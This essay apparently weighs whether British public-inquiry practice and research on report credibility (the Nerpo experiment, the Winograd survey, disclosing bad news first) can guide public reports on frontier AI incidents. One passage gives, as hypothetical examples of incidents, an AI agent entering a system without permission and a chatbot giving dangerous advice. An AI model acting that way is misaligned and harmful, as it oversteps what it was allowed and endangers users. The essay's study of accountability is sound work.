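# Can the Credibility Rules of Public Inquiries Govern Reports on Frontier AI Failures?

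## What public inquiries and AI incident reports are

A public inquiry is a temporary body, outside the executive, that a government minister sets up to investigate a past event in public. British governments have used inquiries for more than a century, after fires, transport accidents, hospital scandals and wars. An AI incident report is a newer kind of document that publicly explains what happened in a specific failure of an AI system and why. Its author may be the company that built the system or an outsider.

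Public inquiries and AI incident reports have different legal bases, but in both cases whoever orders the investigation may be among those at fault. A health minister may set up the inquiry into a failure at the health department, and an AI company may write, or pay someone else to write, the account of what its own model did. Readers can fairly ask why they should believe the findings.

### Public inquiries

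People use the term loosely. The Ministry of Justice, in its *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), defines a public inquiry as a major independent investigation that a minister establishes into events of public concern, such as a tragedy with large loss of life or an apparent breakdown in a public service. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan needed something tighter for his research on how the public receives inquiries. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, set seven criteria:

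- the body is ad hoc, and dissolves once it has done its main task;
- it is formally external to the executive;
- the government or a minister establishes it;
- they do so by choice, and no statute obliges them to;
- its main task is to investigate, rather than to advise;
- it looks at past events;
- it works in a public way, addressing the public as well as the minister who appointed it.

The fourth criterion excludes a permanent accident board that must investigate every serious crash, because nobody has to decide whether to investigate. Sulitzeanu-Kenan also excluded "historical" inquiries, such as the second one into Bloody Sunday, which Tony Blair's government set up in 1998 to examine events of 1972, when a different party was in power. In the remaining cases, the person deciding whether to hold an inquiry could also be responsible for the failure. These cases are the most like a company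 investigating itself, but they are only some of the inquiries Britain holds.

Inquiries used to be rare but have become much more common. Parliament gave them a formal statutory basis in 1921, and by Sulitzeanu-Kenan's count governments used that law only 24 times before 2005, though they also held inquiries under other laws or under none. The Institute for Government counted 69 inquiries launched between 1990 and 2017, compared with 19 in the previous thirty years (*Public inquiries*). In September 2025, 24 were under way or announced, according to Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (*What we do and do not know about public inquiries*, 2025). Ministers tend to choose judges to lead inquiries.

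An inquiry panel cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, although it may state facts from which readers will draw their own conclusions. *Public inquiries* (Williams, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, cites the government's notes to the current law, which give the purpose of an inquiry as helping to restore public confidence by investigating the facts and recommending ways to prevent a repeat. A panel can get the facts right and still fail to restore confidence if people do not believe its report.

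There are two broad types of inquiry, which differ mostly in how they can obtain evidence. A minister sets up a statutory inquiry under the UK's *Inquiries Act 2005*. Its chair can order people to testify and hand over documents, and can take evidence on oath. Anyone who ignores such an order without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. As originally passed, the Act set the penalty in England and Wales at a fine, up to 51 weeks in prison, or both. However, a witness may withhold anything a civil court could not compel them to disclose, such as confidential legal advice.

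A non-statutory inquiry has none of these powers and relies on people's willingness to cooperate, but its chair has more freedom over procedure, including whether to hear witnesses in private. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War was non-statutory. AirQualityNews reported in *Twelve years on, inquiry will probe death of Zane Gbangbola* that ministers have announced another non-statutory inquiry, into the death of seven-year-old Zane during flooding at his home in Surrey more than twelve years earlier.

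A House of Lords committee judged that the lack of legal force reduces public trust in these inquiries. "Public confidence in them is not as high," it wrote, in a passage that Local Government Lawyer quoted in *Ministers attacked for setting up public inquiries with inadequate powers*. One famous case against that judgement is the Hillsborough Independent Panel, which had no statutory powers when it examined the deaths of 97 Liverpool football supporters. Williams describes it as widely seen to have succeeded in uncovering truths that had stayed hidden for decades. Its job was to oversee the release of documents that public bodies already held, so a panel without legal force can evidently do well when the documents are released anyway.

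The gap between statutory and non-statutory inquiries may soon shrink. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, better known as the Hillsborough Law, would place public authorities and officials under a duty of candour, which would legally require them to volunteer what they know and assist investigators fully. According to the Ministry of Justice, the duty would cover statutory inquiries and non-statutory ones that ministers establish, with criminal penalties for breaching it. The legislation was still a bill on 29 October 2026, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough*.

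Every inquiry of either type works from its terms of reference, the written statement of which questions and dates the investigation may cover. These vary widely in length and detail. The terms of the 2003 Hutton Inquiry, into the death of the government scientist David Kelly, required the chair to investigate "the circumstances surrounding the death of Dr Kelly" and little else. According to the Institute for Government, the terms for an inquiry into a Northern Ireland heating subsidy ran to 1,185 words and listed 14 specific questions. Short terms can still be broad. They leave more for the chair to interpret, and critics can then attack the interpretation.

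### AI incident reports

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act as agents. An agent receives a goal and takes a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. An incident might be an agent entering a system without permission, or a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice.

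An incident report is about something that has already happened, whereas the safety assessments that developers publish with new models are mostly about what a model could do. An incident report is also public. A confidential notice to a regulator may contain the same facts, but the public cannot see it and so cannot judge whether to believe it.

AI incident reports now come about in three ways. In the simplest, the company's own staff investigate and the company publishes their findings. The staff have access to the logs, the model and the people who were on duty, but their employer has a reputation to protect.

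A company may instead give access to an outside law firm, security firm or organisation that specialises in testing AI models. The company does not employ these outsiders, but it may have chosen them, paid them and decided what they could look at, so they are not necessarily independent. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, falls into this category.

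Lastly, a public body such as a regulator or an accident board can investigate under its own legal powers. This is the arrangement most like a statutory inquiry, but a public body starts out more separate from a private company than an inquiry into a government failure is from the government. That difference matters for trust, because such an inquiry is still the government indirectly investigating itself.

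### Six powers over an investigation

Calling an investigation "independent" conveys very little, because it can be independent in some respects and not in others. Any investigation requires at least six decisions, and different people can have the power to make each one. The table lists these decisions and, as an example, who makes each one under the Inquiries Act.

| Power | Who holds it in a British statutory inquiry | Why it matters |
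|---|---|---|
| Starting it | The minister | Whoever can start an investigation can also decline to, and then nobody writes a report. |
| Appointing investigators | The minister | The appointer can pick people whose outlook suits them. |
| Setting scope | The minister, after consulting the chair | Investigators cannot pursue a question that lies outside their terms. |
| Obtaining evidence | The chair | Investigators who cannot compel evidence see what others choose to show them. |
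| Controlling publication | The minister, unless the chair takes on the job | Readers cannot weigh what someone has removed. |
| Paying | The minister | A payer can starve an investigation, and investigators who want more work have a reason to please. |

The minister holds five of the six powers by default. The commissioning power, meaning the power to decide that an investigation will happen and to set it up, therefore sits with someone who may have a great deal to lose. The report of the Infected Blood Inquiry, which examined how thousands of patients received contaminated blood products, warned that the decision may fall to someone inclined "to be defensive of their own department", as Williams quotes it. Williams adds that it is hard to know how often self-protection has blocked an inquiry, since the resistance tends to come to light only when an inquiry takes place. Researchers can study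 only the inquiries that ministers agreed to hold, willingly or under pressure.

The UK Parliament put some limits on ministers' control over inquiries. A minister may not appoint anyone to the panel who has a direct interest in the matter, or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably think it affected the panel's impartiality. The minister must tell Parliament who will chair the inquiry and what its terms of reference are. A minister who changes those terms midway must give Parliament the new ones, and a minister who closes the inquiry before it reports must give Parliament written reasons. According to the Institute for Government, as of about 2017 no minister had removed a chair or closed an inquiry early.

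An inquiry's report must be published in full, but the exceptions are fairly wide. Whoever publishes it may withhold material where the law requires it or where they think the public interest does, and the harms they may consider include damage from disclosing commercially sensitive information. Inquiry reports, like AI incident reports, can therefore be redacted, meaning that material is removed before publication. Under the Act, a minister or a chair decides what the public interest requires, whereas after an AI incident the decision is often made by the company under investigation, which is withholding its own sensitive information.

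Arguments at the start of a British inquiry are usually about the decisions in the table. The House of Commons Library's *Statutory public inquiries* (2022) lists the common subjects: who should lead the inquiry, how widely and exactly ministers should define its task, how much it may spend, how long it may take and what procedures it will follow. People who distrust an inquiry from the outset tend to know which of these decisions they object to.

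A company that writes its own incident report holds all six powers. Once it admits outsiders, the two sides can divide the powers in almost any way. A company might let investigators publish freely but decide which records they see, or open every record but keep a right to redact. In this report, "independent commissioning" means that someone other than the investigated body starts the investigation, appoints the investigators and sets the scope. The company may still control evidence, publication and payment, and if it controls the evidence, it can do much to frustrate the investigation.

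### Three meanings of trust

The word "trust" is as ambiguous as "independent". Someone who trusts a report may think it is unbiased, think it is accurate, or change their mind about who is to blame after reading it. These often occur together, but one can occur without the others. Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured them separately in a 2004 experiment on British readers, using an invented scandal over an arthritis drug.

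He asked readers to rate how biased an evaluation of the scandal was on a ten-point scale, then reversed the scale to score credibility. People in his pilot study had trouble understanding a direct question about credibility. He defined credibility as neutrality and independence, and deliberately left out competence. He measured accuracy by asking how well the evaluation represented the affair. To measure blame, he asked whether the minister, the health department and the drug-safety agency were responsible, whether the people in charge should resign, and whether the department and the agency needed reform.

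Whether an account seems neutral, whether it is accurate, and whether it changes how much people blame someone can have different answers. A voter may consider an opposition leader's speech partisan but correct. A judge whom everyone considers neutral may still get the story wrong because the inquiry's terms of reference excluded the important question. A reader who already blamed the minister may find a damning report fair and accurate without blaming the minister any more than before.

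Competence matters more in AI incidents because few readers can check a technical account of why a model behaved as it did. The people best placed to explain it often work for the developer, so readers may consider them both the most expert and the least neutral source available. A measure of perceived bias doesn't capture their perceived expertise.

None of the three measures shows whether a report deserves belief. People may widely disbelieve a correct report that clears the investigated body, or approve of a wrong one that finds the body at fault.

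Sulitzeanu-Kenan's readers rated an inquiry report as less biased than a politician's speech only when the report criticised the government, which he called "conditional credibility". If that holds generally, a minister who appoints a respected judge gains little credibility when the judge clears the department, however honest the judge's work. An AI company that investigates itself has more of the six powers than any minister, and usually no judge leads its investigation. If trust in a report depends on its criticising whoever commissioned it, a report that clears the company may also do little for the company's credibility.

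## The experiment behind the claim

By 2004 many writers on British politics believed that ministers benefited from appointing inquiries, but nobody had tested how the public reacted. Sulitzeanu-Kenan took two of the writers' arguments and designed an experiment for each.

The legal scholar Diana Woodhouse had suggested that a minister who appoints an inquiry seems to share the public's concern, and so does not look like one of the wrongdoers. If so, the appointment should reduce the blame on the minister before any investigation begins. The political scientist Gavin Drewry had proposed a longer-term effect from "borrowed authority". People see judges as neutral, so a judge's verdict on a scandal should count for more than a politician's, and a minister whom a judge clears should benefit. By the same logic, appointing a judge is risky, because a damning report would hurt the minister more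 than a damning speech from the opposition.

Evidence from real inquiries could not settle either argument. Pollsters had not systematically asked the right questions about them, and people have usually heard what newspapers and politicians think of a report before they form their own view. In an experiment, everyone could read the same facts while researchers changed one thing at a time.

### The story and its readers

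Every participant read the same invented news story. In it, the drug-safety agency inside the Department of Health approved an arthritis drug called Nerpo in 2001, and the health minister called it an exciting breakthrough. The department withdrew Nerpo three years later, after 83 people had died and almost 4,000 had suffered serious side effects. A former department pharmacologist then told the BBC that the withdrawal had come almost a year after a public warning in the United States. More than 1,000 people were suing the department and the drug's producer, and the department might have to pay more than £80 million.

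Nerpo was based on Opren, a real arthritis drug that left the British market in 1982 after the same number of deaths. An MP called for a public inquiry into it in 1985. Sulitzeanu-Kenan found the case by searching national newspapers from 1983 to 1993 for failures that had prompted such calls. He avoided the most recent decade to make readers less likely to recognise the story. He added the minister's enthusiastic remark and the damages bill to give readers more reason to hold the minister responsible for what was mainly an agency's error.

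A survey company emailed the questionnaire to members of its panel in the last week of July 2004, and 474 people in the UK took part. They were randomly assigned to six groups, and none of them knew that other versions existed. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups probably come from what they read. The participants were not typical of the country, however. Women made up 64 per cent of them, fewer than 1 per cent were over 65, and 18 per cent intended to vote Labour, compared with 30 per cent in a national poll that summer.

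He dropped anyone who got a simple factual question about the story wrong, which left 399 people. He then weighted the groups so that they matched each other, and roughly matched the country, in gender balance and voting intention. The weighted sample counted as 522, more than the number of people who had answered. Weighting adds no information to a sample, so if the statistical tests treated 522 as the number of people, they made the results look more certain than they were. He reports that every significant effect also appeared without the weights, so the weighting is unlikely to have created the main findings.

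### Appointing an inquiry

Two of the six groups took part in the first experiment. One read only the Nerpo story. The other also learned that the minister had appointed a public inquiry, led by a senior appeal judge, Lord Justice Fields, to investigate "all aspects of the affair". Sulitzeanu-Kenan chose the widest possible terms of reference so that arguments about scope would not affect the result.

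Appointing an inquiry made no detectable difference to how much readers blamed the minister (p = .95). If an inquiry had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 95 per cent of the time. Appointing one had no significant effect on answers to any of the eight questions about blame, which covered the minister, the department and the agency.

Readers gave the minister no credit for calling in a judge, but their judgments of responsibility still reflected who had done what. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agency's responsibility at 8.05, the department's at 7.11 and the minister's at 6.05.

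American researchers later found something similar in four survey experiments, described in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (2017). Public approval did not differ significantly between a president who created a commission and one who acted alone. The parallel is loose, because those commissions help make policy rather than investigate past failures. Still, both results count against the idea that leaders gain public approval simply by handing a problem to somebody else.

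### Judges against politicians

The other four groups read the Nerpo story followed by a one-paragraph verdict on the department. Half of them read an exonerating verdict that no scientific information had indicated a risk in 2001, that the agency had needed time to evaluate the American warning for itself, and that the department managed drug safety responsibly. The rest read a critical verdict that the approval was a mistake, that the agency had failed to act for nearly a year, and that the department may have had a wider problem responding to new information about health risks.

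Sulitzeanu-Kenan also varied the source of the verdict. Some readers read that it came from Lord Justice Fields's inquiry, and others that it came from a speech in the House of Commons. The minister gave the exonerating speech and the leader of the opposition the critical one, each with the same wording as the corresponding inquiry report. The table gives average credibility scores, where a higher score means less perceived bias.

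| Source | Exonerating verdict | Critical verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-led inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Political speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The speeches scored about the same whatever their position, presumably because readers thought both politicians had something to gain. The inquiry report scored 2.09 points higher when it was critical.

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the verdict) depends on the other (the source). Chance alone would produce an interaction this strong less than once in a thousand times. Across both verdicts, inquiry reports scored about 1.4 points higher than speeches on average, but the critical report accounts for nearly all of that lead. When the judge cleared the department, the inquiry's advantage was only 0.28 points, so the average is misleading as evidence that people generally see judges as more neutral than politicians.

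He had reason to expect both inquiry reports to score about as well as the critical one did, since a judge should have no more stake in one outcome than in the other. Instead, readers seemed to decide whether the judge's inquiry was neutral based on what it concluded. He named this result conditional credibility.

### Accuracy, blame and trust in judges

The study's finding is about perceived bias, and its other measures gave different results. The common summary, that the public trusts inquiry reports only when they criticise the government, is therefore too broad.

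Sulitzeanu-Kenan's readers rated the inquiry reports more accurate than the speeches, by 6.68 to 5.78, and the critical verdicts more accurate than the exonerating ones, by 6.92 to 5.43. This time he found no interaction, so there is no sign that the inquiry lost its advantage when it cleared the department. Readers could apparently consider the judge's exoneration almost as biased as the minister's speech and still think it more accurate. However, each group had only about 60 people, so he could easily have missed a small interaction, and he doesn't give separate accuracy scores for the four groups.

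The results on blame are worse for the theory of borrowed authority. On an overall index of responsibility, readers of an exonerating verdict gave an average of 6.97, compared with 7.69 for readers of a critical one. The gap is statistically significant, but there was no sign that it depended on who delivered the verdict. The critical inquiry report was easily the most credible of the four texts, yet it raised blame no more than the same words from the leader of the opposition. The minister's defence of his own department was about as effective at limiting blame as the judge's.

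In other words, how credible readers found an inquiry did not match how much it persuaded them. One plausible reason is that each verdict gave readers arguments they could judge for themselves. Someone who distrusts the minister may still accept that an agency needs time to check a foreign warning. Readers would be less likely to be able to judge the arguments in a technical report on an AI model.

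It is also unclear whether the critical verdicts raised blame, the exonerating ones lowered it, or both, because he does not compare these four groups with the people who read only the story.

Finally, he asked how much readers trusted judges in general to tell the truth. People who had read an inquiry report rated judges 6.26, slightly higher than the 5.69 from people who had read a speech. Whether the report had cleared or criticised the department made no significant difference. Readers who thought Lord Justice Fields's exonerating report was biased did not, as far as he could tell, think any less of judges as a group. A profession can therefore remain respected even when its reputation adds little to the credibility of a member's report.

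### Criticism or agreement

The study's biggest limit is that it used a single story, in which readers found the critical verdict more accurate whoever gave it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan warned that the findings apply to similar situations and that a different story might produce different results, so he called for replications with other stories. His abstract also describes credibility as conditional on the "acceptability of the report content", which is different from whether the report is critical. If acceptability is what matters, people could readily believe a report that clears the government when they already think it behaved well.

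Readers may trust a report that criticises whoever commissioned it, because the criticism is evidence that the investigators were not favouring that person. Or they may trust a report that agrees with what they already believe. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the accused minister appointed the inquiry in every version and the critical report was always the one that matched most readers' own view.

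A researcher could separate the two explanations with a second story, in which most people think the department acted reasonably. If the exonerating report then scored higher, agreement would be the better explanation. The researcher could also keep the Nerpo story but have somebody other than the minister appoint the judge. If readers had been worried about the minister's influence, the exonerating report should recover much of its credibility.

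If readers distrust an AI company's exonerating reports because the company controls the investigation, independent commissioning could help, but it may do very little if they distrust the reports because they already think the company is at fault.

The design also has some smaller weaknesses. As a check, he asked readers to rate how positive or negative each verdict was about the department, with lower scores meaning more negative. The critical text averaged 4.10 and the exonerating one 4.98. The gap is significant but surprisingly small, given that one text accuses the department of a series of mistakes and the other praises its management. Some readers may have misunderstood the scale, or taken the exonerating text as a feeble excuse. If many readers missed the contrast, a report's verdict could have a larger effect than he measured.

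The speaker also changed along with the verdict in these speeches. Nobody read a speech in which the minister admitted the department's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would receive such a speech. It would have been the closest parallel to an AI company publishing a critical report on itself.

Participants also read only one paragraph, but a real inquiry may hold months of hearings and publish a long report, with journalists and victims' families commenting throughout. The terms of reference were as wide as possible, so the results don't show what happens when whoever sets the terms leaves out awkward questions. Sulitzeanu-Kenan took some encouragement from the reception of the Hutton report, which fitted the pattern even though it concerned a very different affair. He noted, however, that only an experiment can compare a report with the one that might have been written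 instead.

No company was under investigation in any version. In the story, claimants were suing Nerpo's producer, but neither verdict covered the producer, and participants were not asked whether it was to blame. Applying the result to reports that companies commission is an analogy, and people may well start with different expectations of a company than of a health department.

### Later studies

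More than twenty years later, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, with the Nerpo story or any other, although Sulitzeanu-Kenan's university lists 52 citations to the paper in the Scopus database.

The nearest follow-up is a survey he ran with the legal scholar Yifat Holzman-Gazit about a real inquiry, the Winograd Commission, which Israel's government had appointed to examine the 2006 war in Lebanon. They polled 1,001 people in September 2006, when the commission was starting work, and 500 of them again in May 2007, after it had published a critical interim report. Eighty per cent of respondents had a high level of trust in that report, according to Paz, who covered the study for the *Jerusalem Post*. The researchers concluded that people were more likely to trust a report the more critical it was.

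The survey also bears on who should appoint an inquiry. Critics had argued that a government could not credibly appoint the panel that would judge it, and had demanded a state commission, whose members the president of Israel's Supreme Court would choose. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release *Anticipating Winograd report* (2008), people cared that a senior judge led the commission, but cared less about whether the court or the government had appointed it. The researchers took this as a refutation of the critics.

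That conclusion goes too far. Everyone in the survey was judging the same government-appointed commission, and its report was critical. People might forgive a government for choosing the panel when the report criticizes it. If Winograd had cleared the government, the method of appointment could have mattered much more, but the survey couldn't test that. The survey also has the same problem as the experiment, since Paz reports that people trusted the findings mainly because they reinforced existing public criticism of how the government had managed the war. In the same article, Sulitzeanu-Kenan himself says that a committee will win trust "only if it reaches conclusions that are accepted by the public".

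The two researchers later made a more careful claim in *Form and Content* (2016), an academic article that used a national panel study of a crisis inquiry. They found that some features of the inquiry's design predicted whether people saw its findings as legitimate, but that the report's content was more strongly and consistently associated with perceived legitimacy. Better design could therefore help, though probably less than its advocates hope.

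Experiments on other kinds of investigation suggest that criticism alone does not earn trust, and that an outside body can lose support by disagreeing with the organisation it oversees. *Does Civilian Oversight Impact Police Legitimacy* surveyed 2,503 people about civilian review boards, which examine complaints against police officers from outside the force. Respondents read about cases in which a board agreed or disagreed with the police chief over an officer's misconduct. Involving a board did not generally increase legitimacy, although it made the process seem fairer to some people, particularly those who already had a negative view of the police. When the board contradicted the chief, trust in both the police and the board could fall. The study measured attitudes to institutions, not whether a particular report was biased, so it doesn't contradict the Nerpo result.

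Research on war reporting points more directly towards agreement. The legal scholar Shiri Krebs tested how readers respond to reports that judge whether soldiers broke the law. Legal verdicts polarised people along political lines, according to *Reports on war crimes should use language that reflects a moral, not legal, orientation*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. In a later article, Krebs (2020) argues that describing the facts of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in legal terms provokes backlash, anger and denial. She tested this idea in a 2017 survey experiment with 2,000 people in Israel.

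Readers' reactions to a finding against an army depended on what they already thought about the military action, which suggests that criticism alone doesn't make a report credible to readers of every political persuasion. But wartime loyalties are unusually strong, and readers may have much less reason to defend a health department or an AI company than their own country's soldiers.

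## Why readers might believe only a critical report

The Nerpo experiment did not settle whether readers suspected the minister's influence over the judge or trusted the judge when he agreed with them. They may instead have applied the everyday rule that people who say something awkward for their own side are probably telling the truth.

An imaginary reader shows how much difference independent commissioning could make. Before opening the report, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the investigated body was at fault (p = 0.7) and a 60 per cent chance that the investigator is reliable (q = 0.6). "Reliable" means free from the commissioner's influence in one example and competent in another. After reading the verdict, she revises her opinion of the investigator using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers are invented and real readers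 don't calculate this way, but the examples show what a perfectly fair-minded person would conclude.

### Suspicion of capture

Suppose there are two kinds of investigator. Free investigators find the truth and report it, while captured ones always clear the body they investigate, because whoever commissioned the work has in effect decided the verdict.

Now imagine 100 investigations that match the reader's expectations. Free investigators run 60 of them, finding fault in 42 and none in 18. Captured investigators run the other 40 and clear the body every time. All 42 critical reports therefore come from free investigators, but only 18 of the 58 exonerating reports do. The reader should be certain that the author of a critical report is free, and should give the author of an exonerating report only a 31 per cent chance. As a formula:

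P(free given clears) = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)] = 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31

A reader who has no grudge against anyone might still believe only a critical report, because she cannot tell an honest judge who clears an innocent department from a captured judge who clears a guilty one.

Independent commissioning would make an exonerating report much more convincing. It might make the reader 95 per cent sure that the investigators are free, and she would still be 85 per cent sure after they exonerated the body. Their report would lower her estimate that the body was at fault from 70 per cent to 10 per cent, compared with 48 per cent under the old arrangement.

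The improvement depends on her noticing the new arrangement and believing in it, and the Winograd survey suggests that how investigators are appointed is not what people care about most. The improvement is also smaller if she is already convinced of the body's guilt. If she started out 95 per cent sure it was at fault, the same change would raise her trust in the author of an exonerating report from 7 per cent to only 49 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a free investigator always finds the truth, which is doubtful if the company still controls the evidence.

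### Agreement with what readers already think

Now suppose that no investigators are captured, but some are incompetent. A competent investigator is always right, and an incompetent one's verdict is no better than a coin toss. The reader thinks 60 per cent of investigators are competent.

Suppose that competent investigators carry out 60 of 100 investigations and produce 42 critical reports and 18 exonerating ones, while incompetent investigators carry out the other 40 and produce 20 of each. A reader who knows these figures should think there is a 68 per cent chance that a critical report came from a competent investigator (42 out of 62), and a 47 per cent chance that an exonerating one did (18 out of 38). Neither the reader nor the investigators are biased in this example. She has more doubts about an investigator who clears the body because that finding conflicts with what she already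 had reason to expect.

"Media Bias and Reputation" (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, uses this logic to explain slanted news. People who can't check a story judge a newspaper's quality partly by whether the story fits what they already believe, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant its coverage towards its readers' beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an article from the university where both men worked, points out that this can happen even if readers don't want their beliefs confirmed and reporters have no views to promote. Investigators who care about their reputations face the same temptation, and one who found nothing wrong might add some criticism to look competent.

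Independent commissioning does not close this gap, because the calculation does not include who appointed the investigator. Greater confidence in investigators' competence would narrow it. If the reader thought 95 per cent of investigators were competent, her trust would be 96 per cent after a critical report and 92 per cent after an exonerating one. But changing the commissioner could raise or lower her opinion of their competence. If she thought outsiders understood an AI company's models poorly, and put the chance of competence at 40 per cent, an exonerating report would leave her only 29 per cent confident that the investigator was competent.

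Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggested that the public may want inquiries to provide "confirmation" as well as facts. In his account, people follow a scandal in the news, decide early who is to blame, and feel they are missing nothing crucial. They call for an inquiry because they want somebody with authority to endorse their verdict. This would explain why people keep demanding inquiries and then dismiss the reports that disappoint them. A committee of MPs had already warned in 2005 that people who disagree with an inquiry's conclusions "may not perceive it as independent and objective".

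He also used this idea to suggest why ministers keep appointing inquiries that do nothing to reduce the blame on them. The opposition, the press and victims' groups may accept a pause in the argument because they hope the report will vindicate them. Even if it doesn't, the government has gained time. He presented this as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, an AI company could gain a similar pause by announcing an outside investigation, whatever the investigators concluded.

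The table gives numbers for the test suggested earlier, a story in which most people expect the body to be innocent. It shows how much the imaginary reader would trust the investigator, starting from a trust of 0.60.

| Explanation and verdict | She expects fault (p = 0.7) | She expects no fault (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture, critical report | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Capture, exonerating report | 0.31 | 0.51 |
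| Agreement, critical report | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Agreement, exonerating report | 0.47 | 0.68 |

If readers suspect capture, the critical report stays ahead whatever they expected. If they go by agreement, the exonerating report overtakes it.

Capture seems to explain the main Nerpo result more naturally, because the question was about bias, and a reader who doubts a judge's competence has no obvious reason to call him biased. But people often call a verdict biased when they mean it is wrong, and the accuracy scores, which favoured the critical verdict whoever delivered it, fit agreement better. Both explanations are probably partly true, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

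### Speaking against one's own interest

When a company writes its own incident report, there is no separate investigator to capture, but readers can still wonder whether the company is candid or self-serving. The capture calculation applies unchanged. If a self-serving company never admits fault, an admission proves candour, while a report that clears the company leaves a 31 per cent chance that it is being candid. On this view, a company needs an independent commissioner to be believed when it clears itself, but not when it admits failure.

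Psychologists have tested the idea since the 1960s. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. A criminal would normally be a poor authority on the subject, but this one had nothing obvious to gain from his position.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken that examined in more detail what listeners suspect. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied whether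 he had previously worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether his audience was the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and tourism businesses.

The lawyer was more persuasive when he took a position that people didn't expect from his background or his audience. When he took the expected position, people's view of him depended on why they had expected it. If he had an environmental past, they considered him sincere but thought his past had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, people considered him insincere, which is a reporting bias.

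An AI company's staff might know what went wrong and leave it out of their report, or they might sincerely share their employer's assumptions about which failures matter. An admission of fault is good evidence against deliberate concealment, but much weaker evidence that they don't share those assumptions.

Such experiments have not always found the expected effect. Wood cites one from 1968 in which a speaker who took the predictable side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. The Nerpo readers showed a similar split between how credible they found a verdict and how much it changed their minds. Wood also suspected that the advantage of an unexpected position would disappear if listeners strongly disagreed with it, because they would look for another reason the speaker had taken it.

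Trust also depends on whose interest the speaker goes against. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) had 66 students read the opening of a letter about who should receive a university scholarship. In some versions only one student could win, and the writer argued either for himself or for a rival. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated his trustworthiness 1.86 when he backed the rival and 0.83 when he backed himself.

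In other versions the scholarships would go to a whole group. The writer, a Black student whose parents had not attended the university, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. Readers trusted him no more when he argued against his own group (0.87) than when he supported it (1.36), and the difference could easily be due to chance. A follow-up with 48 people added a white writer whose parents were alumni and found almost identical scores of 1.42 and 1.38. Petty and colleagues suggest that readers may see a person who argues against his own group as selfless, disloyal or both.

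A company that admits fault in its own name is like the student who backs his rival. A named employee who criticises the company is more like the student who argues against his group, and readers may wonder whether the employee holds a grudge. Lord Justice Fields is like neither student, because he had nothing obvious to lose by criticising the health department. So the rule about speaking against one's interest explains little of the Nerpo result, though it could explain much about how people receive company reports.

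Petty and colleagues describe earlier research in which people examined an argument less carefully when the speaker had gone against his own interest, apparently because they already trusted him. The effect was clearest among people who do not particularly enjoy thinking hard. Readers could therefore examine a company's confession less carefully than its denial.

### Organisations that announce their own failures

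Public relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before somebody else does. The term comes from the courtroom. In mock trials, jurors found a defendant more credible, and were less likely to convict him, when his own side revealed the damaging evidence before the prosecution could.

Experiments generally find some benefit to companies from disclosing a problem before a third party does, but disagree about which companies benefit. *Softening the blow* (2014) found that disclosing first greatly reduced the damage to companies with a poor reputation, because people found them more trustworthy, but made no difference to companies with a good one. But Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018), who tested 273 Dutch participants, found that disclosing first led to higher trust and more willingness to buy when the organisation had a good reputation. The two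 experiments used different scenarios, so neither refutes the other, but together they make it hard to predict how disclosing first would affect a particular AI company.

Readers' awareness of the motive may matter more. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that disclosing first was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. When a well-known AI developer publishes a confession, journalists and rival companies are likely to point out that motive.

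Those experiments used hypothetical scenarios. *Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra, 2018) studied a real announcement by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. The AFM had been supervising a review in which banks were supposed to compensate firms over complex interest-rate contracts. The banks made serious mistakes, the AFM did not supervise them rigorously enough, and the firms did not get their money on time. In June 2016 the AFM was about to publicise a highly critical outside report on its performance, and the researchers knew the date in advance.

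They surveyed 819 people five days before the announcement, and 564 of them again two days after it. In the second survey, they randomly assigned people to read the AFM's press release, one of three real news articles about the affair, or nothing. Everyone rated the regulator's competence, its concern for the public and its integrity on five-point scales.

Perceived competence fell by 0.22 points among people given nothing to read, probably because many of them had already seen the news. It fell by 0.26 among those who read the press release, and by about 0.5 among those who read any of the articles, one of which had the headline "Comedy of errors at AFM". None of the texts made a significant difference to perceived integrity or concern for the public compared with reading nothing.

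The AFM could therefore disclose its own failure without any detectable extra loss of trust, though it did not gain any either. This is weaker support for self-disclosure than it seems, because the press release focused on apologies and improvements while the articles focused on what had gone wrong. Readers may have thought better of the AFM after the press release because they learned less from it about the mistakes. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the content.

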